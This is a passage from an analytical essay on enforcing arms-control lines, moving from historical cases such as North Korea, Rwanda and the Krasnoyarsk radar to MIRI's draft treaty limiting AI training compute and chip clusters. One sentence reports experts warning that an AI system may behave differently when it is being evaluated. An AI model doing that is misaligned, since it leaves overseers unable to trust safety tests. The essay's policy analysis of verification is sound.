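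On the day of North Korea's first nuclear test, President Bush called the test unacceptable, but he warned against the transfer of nuclear weapons or material to other states or to terrorists. Once North Korea had crossed the line against having a bomb, he drew a new one that it had not yet crossed.

The governments that might have done more had good reasons to hold back. Seoul, a city of about ten million people, lies within range of North Korean artillery. In 1994, when the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, American planners estimated that the first three months of a war would kill or wound about 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean soldiers. North Korea could already deter an attack before it had tested a nuclear weapon. China, whose trade sustained North Korea, feared a collapse on its border more than a North Korean bomb.

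Iran's breach was much less clear. It was still a member of the NPT in June 2025, and the treaty does not forbid enrichment under inspection. Iran had enriched uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade and well beyond what its power reactors needed, but it had not built a weapon. The American director of national intelligence had told Congress in March that it was not building one. Israel nevertheless attacked Iran on 13 June, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June.

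| | North Korea in 2006 | Iran in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Position on the NPT | Claimed to have left | Member |
| Nuclear weapon | Tested one | None |
| Retaliation an attacker had to expect | Artillery fire on Seoul, possibly a nuclear weapon | Missiles at Israel and at American bases |
| Great power promising to defend it | China, under a treaty of 1961 | None |
| Response | UN sanctions, then offers of fuel | Israeli and American bombing |

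The power to retaliate explains these responses better than the clarity of the violation does. If clarity determined the response, the entries in the table's bottom row would be swapped. By June 2025 Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's main ally in Lebanon, and had damaged Iran's air defenses. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel in twelve days and killed about thirty people, far fewer than the estimates for Korea.

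Two cases are too few to isolate one cause. Israel regarded an Iranian bomb as a threat to its existence and was willing to act almost alone, whereas South Korea's government in 2006 preferred to engage with the North. The bombing also wasn't the kind of collective response a treaty would need, since many governments condemned it as illegal. The United States and Israel launched a much larger attack on 28 February 2026. Iran then struck several Gulf states and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, so the attackers and their neighbors suffered considerably more than they had the year before.

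The comparison suggests that a violator is easiest to stop before its violation is complete, which is why the 1946 consultants wanted the warning to come at the uranium mining stage.

Roberts worried in 2001 that an openly nuclear North Korea might lead its neighbors to abandon the treaty. South Korea and Japan have not built nuclear weapons, though both have American security guarantees. Enforcement of sanctions has been mixed. China agreed to severe restrictions on North Korean exports in 2016 and 2017, after further nuclear tests and the first intercontinental missiles, which shows that clear and repeated provocation can change a reluctant government's position. But in March 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

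### Avoiding the word

One remedy for weak responses is to write the response into the rule, so that finding a violation automatically triggers a penalty. This can work badly when the officials who decide whether a violation occurred would also have to act on that finding. If they don't want the penalty, they can refuse to find a violation.

In April 1994 extremists in Rwanda's government began a campaign of murder against the Tutsi minority that killed at least half a million people in about a hundred days. The Genocide Convention of 1948 obliges its members to prevent and punish genocide. A Pentagon discussion paper of 1 May advised caution about using the word "genocide", because State Department lawyers feared that a finding of genocide "could commit [the US government] to actually 'do something'". Eighteen American soldiers had died in a battle in Somalia in October 1993, and the administration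 did not want another African mission.

For weeks American spokespeople would say only that "acts of genocide" had occurred in Rwanda. On 10 June a reporter asked how many acts of genocide it takes to make genocide, and the State Department's spokeswoman replied that she was not in a position to answer. The officials had treated genocide as a matter of degree, implying that too few such acts had occurred to qualify.

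The convention probably did not require what they feared. It does not say what a distant member must do to prevent genocide, and the State Department itself advised in May that using the word would have no particular legal consequences. They feared public pressure more than a lawsuit. In September 2004 Secretary of State Colin Powell said that Sudan's government was committing genocide in Darfur and added that this required no new American action. Separating the word from any duty made it easier to use but also less effective.

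Egypt is an even plainer example. American law prohibits most aid to a government whose elected leader was removed in a military coup. On 3 July 2013 the Egyptian army arrested President Mohamed Morsi, suspended the constitution and installed a new head of state. The African Union suspended Egypt two days later. The United States was giving Egypt's army $1.3 billion a year, partly to support the country's peace with Israel. At the end of July the State Department's spokeswoman said that the law did not require the government to decide whether a coup had taken place, and that deciding was not in the national interest.

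The penalty was all or nothing, so officials who wanted a modest response had to avoid the finding. In October they withheld some aircraft, tanks and cash without making it, and they resumed deliveries in 2015.

Congress had faced the same problem with Pakistan's bomb. A 1985 law allowed aid to continue only if the president certified every year that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and Bush gave that certification through 1989, while Pakistan was helping the United States arm the Afghans fighting the Soviet army. Bush declined in 1990, the year after the last Soviet troops left. Pakistan's program had also advanced by then, so both the evidence and the politics had changed.

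Officials can also avoid declaring a violation when a treaty sets a numerical limit. Wallop complained that Senator Joseph Biden had mentioned in passing that the Soviet Union had more than the 2,400 missile launchers and bombers SALT II permitted, but had not called this a violation. The United States had not ratified SALT II, which gave Biden some reason for restraint. Wallop thought the deeper reason was that people who wanted further agreements did not find it useful to conclude that the Soviet Union had violated this one.

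Automatic penalties therefore need careful design. A treaty can let a body that will not bear the burden of the response decide whether a breach has occurred. The African Union's law did not do this in Chad's case, but the Rwandan example suggests that treaties should. Graduated penalties also help, because governments have less reason to misdescribe a breach if admitting it commits them only to a mild first step.

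### Baruch's demand for punishment without a veto

The American plan of 1946 tried to make punishment certain by ensuring that no country could veto it. Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June and listed offenses that should bring immediate penalties, including having an atomic bomb, separating material for one, and seizing a plant belonging to the international authority. Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto any such penalty. Baruch said there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

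His worry was reasonable, because the Soviet Union was the most likely of the five countries with a veto to build a bomb in secret, and it could have blocked its own punishment. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, recounts that the Soviet delegation made its own proposals five days later and that the two positions hardly changed afterward. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on atomic weapons first and refused to give up the veto. The commission recorded a stalemate in May 1948, and by the time the talks ended in November 1949, the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

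Dean Acheson, whose committee had produced the original report, thought Baruch's addition was a mistake. Only the United States could have punished the Soviet Union, and only by war. In his memoirs he wrote that Moscow could see the clause only as an attempt to turn the United Nations into an alliance behind an American threat. Outvoting the Soviet Union ten to one would not have forced it to comply. Other governments that were willing to fight could have done so without the Council's permission by claiming self-defense, and winning the vote would not have persuaded those that were unwilling.

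This objection seems right when a great power breaks the rule itself, but it is less decisive when a great power protects another violator. Recent events involving Iran come close to testing the second case. When the Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran in 2015, it adopted a "snapback" procedure. Any party to the nuclear deal could complain of a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France or the United States could veto that vote, so the procedure was designed to make the veto protect the states enforcing the deal.

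Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025. Russia and China tried to stop it and lost, and the UN sanctions came back into force at the end of September. Russia and China then declared the move invalid and said they would not apply the sanctions. The voting rule therefore gave the European governments legal authority they would otherwise have lacked. That authority probably made it easier for banks and shipping companies in many countries to refuse Iranian business, but it couldn't make China stop buying Iranian oil.

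### When a clear line makes a difference

In the ten-state example, if the benefit *b* to each responder stays at 5, a clear line can change the outcome only when the cost of responding is between 2 and 5. After a graded breach, a state at the cut-off has a 0.4 chance of success, so it will respond only if the cost is no more than 2. When a breach is common knowledge, a joint response is possible at any cost up to 5. If the cost is below 2, the states will act on a graded breach too, and if it is above 5, they won't act on any breach.

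The Rhineland and North Korea fall into the highest range of risk, at least as governments judged it at the time. The British Cabinet weighed a war it thought it might lose against the return of German soldiers to German towns. Governments considering force against North Korea had to consider a retaliatory attack on Seoul. Better evidence or a clearer definition of a violation would not have changed either calculation.

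The EU case shows that governments may leave a violation unanswered even when they could bear the consequences of responding. Several finance ministers feared setting a precedent that could later apply to their own budgets, though none feared an invasion, and those who wanted enforcement could not form a majority. The benefit *b* was probably negative for some of the governments whose votes were needed for a response.

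Clarity looks most useful when governments already want roughly the same thing, are able to act, and hesitate mainly because they are unsure whether the rule forbids what they have found. The only success among the four cases that Koch and colleagues studied comes close to meeting these conditions. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward. In 1983 the United States found the Soviet Union building one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that was 700 kilometers from the nearest border and did not face outward.

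American officials had many other complaints about Soviet compliance in the same years. Wallop describes senators arguing over whether the Soviet Union was practicing "rapid" reloading of missile silos, though the two sides had never agreed on what "rapid" meant. In the case of the radar, they could point to its location and the direction it faced. For six years two American administrations rejected every Soviet explanation and compromise, and in September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy the radar.

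Gorbachev's wish for better relations with the West contributed a lot to this, and Koch and colleagues say that an earlier Soviet government might have held out longer. The demands on the United States were also unusually light, since it mostly had to keep saying no. It also didn't have to persuade its allies, who doubted that the radar mattered much. Koch and colleagues consider it extremely doubtful that the allies would have insisted on the radar's removal for six years if they had been parties to the treaty.

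## Which line an AI monopoly could defend

Unlike the Krasnoyarsk radar, an AI training run has no outward features that reveal a violation. It happens inside a data center, and the same computers may have been used the week before to answer customers' questions. If only one international body is allowed to develop frontier AI, governments need a rule whose violation several of them can observe.

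Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the most detailed proposal. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. One version of the draft agreement, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The other is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

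Neither version creates a strict monopoly, because nobody, not even an international body, could carry out large training runs without an approved exception. But Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions. National governments could also face much the same limits under a monopoly.

The main limits are identical in both versions. The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. It also bans post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP, and requires developers' governments to report any run above 10²² FLOP in advance. Any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s has to be in a declared facility open to monitoring. The H100 is an Nvidia data-center chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000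 in 2025.

Scher and colleagues call these numbers guesses that need further study. The training limit is already strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Five possible lines

The draft combines several prohibitions that a treaty could also use separately. The table compares five by the properties that make a threshold salient and those that matter for a coalition.

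| Forbidden act | Discrete? | Visible to many states? | Stable over time? | Room for gradual approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any national frontier training | Only in wording, since "frontier" is a matter of degree | Poorly | No, because the frontier moves | Large, by staying just behind the frontier |
| Possessing an undeclared cluster of AI chips | Yes, except near the size limit | Well for very large clusters, poorly for small ones | Fairly | Moderate, through many small clusters |
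| A training run above a FLOP limit | No, but precise | Only with access to the facility | No, because training gets more efficient | Large, through runs just below the limit |
| Building a system with a named capability | Rarely | Only through tests, once the system exists | Yes, if the tests remain valid | Large, because capabilities grow by degrees |
| Named kinds of research | Sometimes | Very poorly | Only until researchers find new methods | Large, through neighboring research |

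The undeclared cluster is probably the best of the five lines for a coalition that has to act together. It is the nearest equivalent to the unlicensed uranium mine of 1946, because inspectors who find a cluster only have to check whether it is on the register, not work out what it is for.

The size limit is still a number, so governments could disagree about whether a room holds the equivalent of 15 H100s or 17, but they are unlikely to consider sanctions over such a room. The clusters that matter most have thousands of chips, which puts them far enough above the limit for a cut-off to hold in the model by Hoffman and colleagues. An intelligence service that mistakes 8,000 chips for 12,000 can still be sure that the cluster exceeds the limit of 16.

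Confirming that a building holds AI chips at all is harder. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find clusters of 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find. In an earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart are more cautious. They calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and cite an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so a government could hide such a cluster among them.

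A ban on any national frontier training is easier to explain to voters than a register of chips. The blog post *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (tsvibt, 2024) suggests that a clearer proposal might attract political support and give researchers who feel trapped in a race something to coordinate on. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across all cognitive tasks. The suggestion fits Schelling's account of focal points, but the post gives no evidence for it.

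The word "frontier" makes this line harder to defend. "No gas" worked because the permitted amount was zero. "No national AI training" would also set the amount at zero, but it would forbid a hospital to train a program that reads X-rays, and almost no government would accept that. The rule therefore needs an adjective such as "frontier" or "advanced", and governments would again have to decide how much is too much. A country could keep its systems one step behind the monopoly's and claim that it had never reached the frontier.

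A FLOP limit replaces the adjective with a number. Scher and colleagues argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over vague wording, and they cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. But the two countries still disputed whether tests stayed under that limit. American scientists had to estimate the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves, with large errors, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations that many seismologists doubted. The United States and the Soviet Union did not ratify the treaty until 1990, after agreeing on better ways to measure the tests.

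The 1963 treaty had banned all nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It led to some quarrels about radioactive debris leaking from underground tests, but nobody had to estimate the size of an atmospheric explosion to know that it was illegal.

Outsiders would find a training run even harder to measure than an underground explosion. A satellite can photograph a data center but can't count the computations inside. Emery-Xu and colleagues are probably right that a flat limit on computing would reveal violations sooner than a rule about acceptable uses, but only if inspectors are in the building or have records they can trust.

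### Capabilities, outcomes and red lines

People fear what an AI system could do, not the amount of computation used to train it, so the most natural rule would ban dangerous capabilities directly. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer this, but nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before training it. A developer could therefore break the rule by accident, and other governments would learn of the violation only once the dangerous system existed.

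Some proposals go further and define the forbidden system by its outcome, as any AI that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* explains that this fails because the law can't take effect until the extinction has happened, when nobody is left to enforce it.

*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* recommends strict liability, under which a company is responsible for creating a risky situation regardless of its intent or whether harm followed. Product-safety law and export controls already work this way. For AI, the essay calls for lawmakers to define the prohibited category before any harm occurs, following the model of nuclear treaties, which banned concrete steps toward a weapon.

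The argument is strongest against a rule that waits for actual harm. A rule against systems that *could* cause extinction might apply earlier, but somebody would have to prove what the system could do. Experts would disagree, so a government reluctant to impose sanctions could always find one who thought the system was harmless.

A broader campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, has tried to collect prohibitions that many governments might accept. Supporters presented it at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025 and asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. Its organizers included The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit. On 4 December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met in London to discuss which limits might work, and The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports the results.

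The participants discussed seven areas, from the manipulation of children to military escalation, and their suggestions did not reflect full consensus. The limits they suggested vary greatly in clarity. One would forbid any AI system able to launch nuclear weapons on its own. This is a qualitative line, but compliance would be very hard to check because nuclear powers keep their command systems secret. Another would keep systems with "superhuman persuasion" abilities off the market if they could shift beliefs on a scale that threatened the autonomy of a large proportion of users. This is a graded standard, because someone has to decide how large a proportion is too large.

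Participants also considered banning systems that update their own internal parameters in real time. This ban would leave less to judgment because it would apply to a specific technical act. But they noted that any limit on AI-driven self-improvement in general would look arbitrary, since developers were already using AI systems to help train other AI systems. Schelling would not object to a limit just because it was arbitrary, but it is harder to create a shared expectation about where to stop when the leading companies have already passed most of the obvious stopping points.

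Tests for dangerous capabilities may also be unreliable. According to The Future Society, participants warned that an AI system may behave differently when it is being evaluated. If so, passing a test does not show how the system will behave in use, and each government can give the result as much weight as suits it.

Many participants thought red lines would be purely symbolic without technical ways to verify compliance. They broadly favored gradual progress through procurement rules, industry regulations and existing coalitions over waiting for an ambitious treaty. That is a reasonable judgment about what governments would accept soon, but the gradual approach would produce different rules in different countries. A coalition can't easily respond together to an act that only some of its members have prohibited.

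### Replacing intent with an act

The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as any AI whose cognitive abilities so far exceed human ones that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could enforce a ban that rested on this definition alone, because a government would say, perhaps sincerely, that it was training a translation program.

A clause in both versions gets around the problem. AI development that breaks the training limits without the international body's authorization "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". If inspectors find a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, they have to show only that it exceeded the limit and that the body hadn't authorized it. They don't need internal emails or a confession to prove what the developers wanted. Like the 1946 consultants' plan, the clause makes the operation illegal whatever its motive.

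However, the clause applies to breaches of Article IV, which contains the FLOP limits, but not to breaches of Article V, which covers undeclared clusters. If inspectors find 10,000 undeclared chips that are switched off, the owner has broken the agreement, but the draft does not presume that the owner was trying to build a superintelligence. The presumption would be more useful if it also covered large undeclared clusters, which outsiders can observe more easily than breaches of the FLOP limits.

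The other difficulty is that the presumption is equally severe for every breach. A company that miscalculates and exceeds the limit by 1 percent is in the same legal position as a secret military program. Governments might hesitate to accuse a friendly country of trying to build something that could destroy humanity when its engineers had made a small mistake. American officials avoided the word "genocide" over Rwanda for a similar reason. A treaty could reduce this reluctance by reserving the presumption for runs far above the limit or deliberate concealment, and letting inspectors report other breaches without applying it.

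### What the numbers permit

The limit on undeclared clusters supports the limit on training. If nobody can have much unmonitored computing power, nobody can finish a forbidden training run within a useful time, and the calculation behind this is simple enough to check.

An H100 is rated at 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, a common format for AI. At that speed, sixteen H100s can do about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would take about 63 million seconds, or two years, to do 10²⁴ operations.

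| Limit in the draft | Size in FLOP | Time for 16 H100s at full rated speed |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 10²² | 7.3 days |
| Post-training | 10²³ | 73 days |
| Training | 10²⁴ | 2 years |

Training seldom reaches the chips' rated speed. At 40 percent of it, the largest run would take five years. Scher and colleagues also get two years, but they assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers, which doubles the rated speed, and run at half the doubled speed.

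The middle row of the table is more worrying than the last. Sixteen undeclared H100s could reach the post-training limit in ten or eleven weeks. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and the developers of many have published the parameters. Someone with a small hidden cluster could download one of these models and modify it beyond the legal limit. The definitions also don't specify whether several post-training runs on the same model, each just below 10²³ FLOP, count as one. If they don't, a developer could use salami tactics, although each run would be large enough to need advance approval.

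The cluster limit has a similar weakness. Twenty-five rooms with 16 H100s each could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month at full speed, ignoring losses from slow connections between them. Under the draft, chips networked to work together count as one cluster even if they are in different places, so this setup would be illegal. But an inspector who visited one room would see a lawful number of chips and would have to trace the room's connections to discover the violation.

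Scher and Thiergart consider this kind of distributed training a serious problem for verification. They give the example of a run that needs 100,000 H100s split among 20 sites. Even if splitting the run made it 30 percent more expensive, a government that wanted to evade an agreement could afford it.

A limit below 16 chips would help. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes 8 chips as clearly safe, and Scher and colleagues accept that the limit may have to fall to that number. This would double all the times in the table, but inspectors would have to find even smaller clusters.

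### A limit that moves and a limit that stays

A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP can produce more capable systems over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability with less computing. All these calculations leave that out. Scher and colleagues use an estimate by Anson Ho and others that the amount of computing needed falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, 10²⁴ FLOP would do what had once taken 9 × 10²⁴, more than DeepSeek-R1 used. An unchanged limit would then permit systems it was meant to prevent.

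Ho and colleagues studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about five to fourteen months. That interval corresponds to an efficiency gain of between 1.8 and 5.3 times per year, or between about 3 and 28 times over two years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match after two years | Time 16 H100s would then need to match an original run of 10²⁴ FLOP |
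|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 220 days |
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 81 days |
| 5.3 times | 28 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 26 days |

At the fastest rate, a lawful training run after two years would match one slightly larger than outside estimates for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Scher and Thiergart point out that AI systems may begin to do much of this research themselves, which could make progress faster than in the past. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

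Lowering the limits every year to offset a threefold gain a year would bring the training limit down from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years and 1.2 × 10²² after four. That is almost as low as the level at which training runs only have to be reported under the original draft. The limit on undeclared clusters would fall from 16 H100s to less than one after three years, so inspectors would have to look for single chips.

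A fixed limit can become familiar enough that ministers and journalists know when somebody has exceeded it, but it gradually stops measuring the danger. Changing the limit every year keeps it closer to the danger, but few people will know the current figure, and a violator can claim to have followed last year's. The American limit for supercomputers had the same problem, except that it had to rise, while an AI limit would have to fall. Lowering a limit is politically harder because it makes previously legal activities illegal.

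Both versions allow changes without a new treaty. The head of the technical body can lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lasts only 30 days unless the executive council approves it. In the website draft, the council has 15 members and decides by majority vote. Scher and colleagues start with a council of only the United States and China, and either can veto a change. A lower limit could come into force, restrict a Chinese or American company, and lapse after 30 days because that company's government vetoed it.

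Setting the limit well below the dangerous level can soften the dilemma. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at 10²⁶ FLOP with current methods. A limit of 10²⁴ leaves a hundredfold margin, which would last a little over four years if efficiency tripled each year. It would last almost eight years under the slower estimate and less than three under the faster one. The drafters chose a low limit partly for this reason, though they stress that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous.

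A treaty could also give the public a simple rule to remember, that nobody may have an undeclared AI cluster or train a large model without a license, and define "large" in an annex that experts adjust. Lowering the size limit on a published schedule would be better than changing it irregularly, since everyone could see years ahead what it would be. Governments would still need one official source for the current number, but whether to respond would always depend on whether the developer had a license.

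### Banning the research behind efficiency gains

The MIRI draft tries to avoid the dilemma by restricting research that would make training more efficient. If nobody develops better training methods, a fixed FLOP limit keeps its meaning. The FLOP limit is the draft's most precise line, but it works only as long as the limit on research, the least precise line, also works.

The two versions define the forbidden research differently. The website draft covers any improvement to frontier methods that would increase capabilities or efficiency, as well as research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Scher and colleagues cover only improvements to general-purpose systems that would "significantly increase" their capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computing needed. Their version is easier for scientists to accept, but "significantly" and "dramatically" turn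 a fairly clear ban into a matter of degree. The international body would decide what counts as significant, which is better than leaving it to each government, but researchers would often have to ask before they knew whether their work was forbidden.

Scher and colleagues propose that the international body keep a list of approved techniques and allow training runs above 10²² FLOP to use only those. Inspectors would then check whether a new method is on the list, much as they would check whether a cluster is on the register, and wouldn't have to judge whether the method is dangerous.

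Research on a smaller scale is much harder to observe. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. A group that small could be interviewed, and informants could report a secret project. But an entirely new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Satellites would not detect them, and governments would depend on informants whose claims others might not believe.

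LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* relies heavily on this kind of line. It proposes that the United States stop restricting China's access to chips in return for a Chinese ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems improve their own successors. Such a deal might be easier to reach than a treaty that limits everyone's chips. But the United States would be giving up a restriction on physical objects for a promise about research, which is much harder to check, so it would need strong inspections to make the exchange worthwhile.

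Under the MIRI draft, almost everybody stops improving frontier AI, but an international monopoly would continue the research inside one institution, and its discoveries could leak. Each leak would reduce the computing that a secret national program needed, so the monopoly's own discoveries could undermine the limits that protected it.

### Licenses and exceptions

A ban on all large training runs would also stop some useful ones. Both versions therefore let the international body approve exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities it considers safe, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

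The line can stay clear even if some projects are licensed. The body has to judge whether a medical project is safe, but it does so only once, before the project starts. If inspectors later find a large run, governments can simply check whether it had a license. This works better than a ban on "unsafe" training, under which each government would judge safety afterwards, when it already knew what it would have to give up to respond.

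In the website draft, a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP counts as approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend the period. A government could then defend a suspicious run by saying that it had sent a report and heard nothing, and the others would have to decide whether the report had been complete. Scher and colleagues require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility, so other governments could check whether the developer has the document.

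Other governments also need to know which licenses exist. Under the website draft, the agency keeps information about declared runs to itself unless it finds a violation. Scher and colleagues would share it with the United States and China. Neither arrangement would let other governments check immediately whether a particular run is legal. A public register could list the location, dates and maximum size of each licensed run without revealing its code or data.

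Exceptions above the limit create a different risk, because a facility licensed to train a large self-driving system has the chips and staff to train something else. Inspectors would have to tell a permitted large run from a forbidden one, which is close to the problem that led the 1946 consultants to reject national plutonium plants. A monopoly could avoid this by doing the exceptional runs in its own facilities and giving the finished systems to the countries that wanted them. Governments would lose some control over their projects, but any national run above the limit would then be a violation.

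### Chips already in national hands

In 1946 very few plants could produce material for a bomb, and the United States had almost all of them. Companies, universities and government agencies in many countries already use AI chips. A treaty can't treat the existence of these chips as a danger signal unless it first has them all destroyed or confiscated, so the MIRI draft forbids undeclared clusters and gives governments 120 days to declare them.

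The line's usefulness depends on how accurate that first inventory is. If inspectors find 3,000 missing chips a year later, the government can say that a company had overlooked them, and others will have to decide whether to believe it. Syria's list of its chemical weapons sites was also incomplete. Scher and colleagues consider starting with the largest data centers and adding smaller ones in stages, which would give inspectors time to prepare but also give governments more time to hide chips.

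New chips are easier to track than old ones. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories necessary for AI chip production, and recommend tracking chips from there instead of searching for secret data centers. They note that more than 80 percent of data-center power goes to work other than AI, and that some sites run classified government networks that no country would want foreign inspectors to enter. For such sites, Scher and colleagues allow less intrusive methods, with more automated monitoring and less physical access. This may be necessary to get military powers to join, but it weakens the evidence about the sites other governments suspect most.

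Defining AI chips is also difficult. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no sharp boundary separates them from other advanced chips, so they base the limit on total computing power. This keeps the limit from loosening as chips get faster, since a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. But the limit applies to more people as computing gets cheaper. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. At that rate, the equivalent of 16 H100s would cost about $135,000 after five years, and more universities and small companies would own an undeclared cluster by mistake.

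Declared chips raise the most serious concern. A country with 100,000 H100s in a registered facility obeys the rules until it starts a forbidden run. At 40 percent of their rated speed, the chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours and 10²⁶ in 29 days. Both times are far shorter than the year of warning that the consultants of 1946 expected. Scher and colleagues concede that dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might extend the warning to a decade or more, but they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI services.

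A partial remedy is to make the start of a forbidden training run physically visible. Chips must exchange far more data to train a model than to answer questions with a finished one (inference). If the international body allows only slow connections between groups of chips, the groups can still serve customers but can't efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. A government that wanted to train a large model would first have to rewire the building or expel the inspectors. Either act would be about as clear a sign as an unlicensed uranium mine, but other governments might have only weeks to respond.

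## From a proven AI violation to a joint response

Governments that discover a forbidden AI project may have only weeks to stop it, so a treaty has to settle in advance what they will do. MIRI's draft treaty, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets out the steps in three articles. A complaint leads to an inspection, then to penalties and, as a last resort, to force.

### An undeclared cluster, day by day

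Suppose a technician flees a country that has joined the treaty and tells the treaty's agency that a disused aluminum smelter there holds 10,000 H100 chips. The country's register doesn't list the site, and satellite images show new cooling equipment on the roof. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, the chips would need about 12 megawatts, which a smelter's power connection could easily supply.

Under Article XI, a government that suspects a violation sends its complaint to the accused government and to the agency's director-general and executive council. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.

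The clear line is very useful here because the draft already rules out most excuses. The government can't say the chips were only passing through, since it must announce any transfer 14 days ahead. It can't say they are broken, since broken chips count as working until the agency certifies their destruction. It also can't claim a peaceful purpose. Almost the only excuses left are that the building holds no AI chips or that the government didn't know about them.

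If nobody believes this, the council can order a challenge inspection. Five of its 15 seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, but none of them has a veto and eight votes are enough. The accused government then has to admit inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search anyone who leaves. If the council takes a day to vote, inspectors could arrive about a week after the complaint. A government with strong evidence could skip the exchange of letters and request an inspection at once, in which case inspectors would arrive in about two days.

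A day's warning of an inspection is enough time to wipe every disk in the building. If the treaty limited only the size of training runs, that might destroy the evidence of a violation. But 10,000 H100s fill about 1,250 servers weighing over 100 kilograms each, which would be hard to move past people watching the gates. Refusing to let inspectors in would itself be a clear breach, because everyone would know the hour by which they had to be admitted.

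The procedure has two weak spots. The first is that both the accused government and its accuser must approve the inspectors, so the accused could keep objecting to names while claiming to cooperate. The agency is supposed to prevent this by maintaining lists of approved inspectors. The second is the quorum of ten members, two-thirds of the council. Eight members would have to withhold their votes to defeat an inspection, but only six would have to stay away to prevent any decision.

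Once the inspectors report, the council decides whether the country has violated the treaty. It can then require more monitoring, require the country to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which can include military force. The draft doesn't specify which offense should bring which measure, so all 15 members could agree that the smelter held 10,000 undeclared chips and still disagree about what to do.

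| Step | Time limit | What governments have to decide | Help from a clear line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint and reply | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to explain | Whether the site is on the register | A lot |
| Inspection | Access within 24 hours | Whether the evidence is credible | Some |
| Finding | None | Whether undeclared chips were there | A lot |
| Council measures | None | How severe to be | Little |
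| Protective Actions | None | Whether the project aims at superintelligence, and whether to risk a fight | Very little |

Training at the smelter would continue while governments go through these steps. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s would exceed the draft's training limit in about three days, before the reply to the complaint was due. But they would need almost ten months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit. Nobody knows where the real danger starts, but if it is around that level, there would be time to spend a week on an inspection. With 100,000 chips, the same run would take 29 days, and the inspection would use about a quarter of that time.

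### Acting without the council

Article XII lets any party take Protective Actions against a state without waiting for the council, whether or not that state has joined the treaty. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing a facility. Except in an emergency, the party should first try sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must also state publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop.

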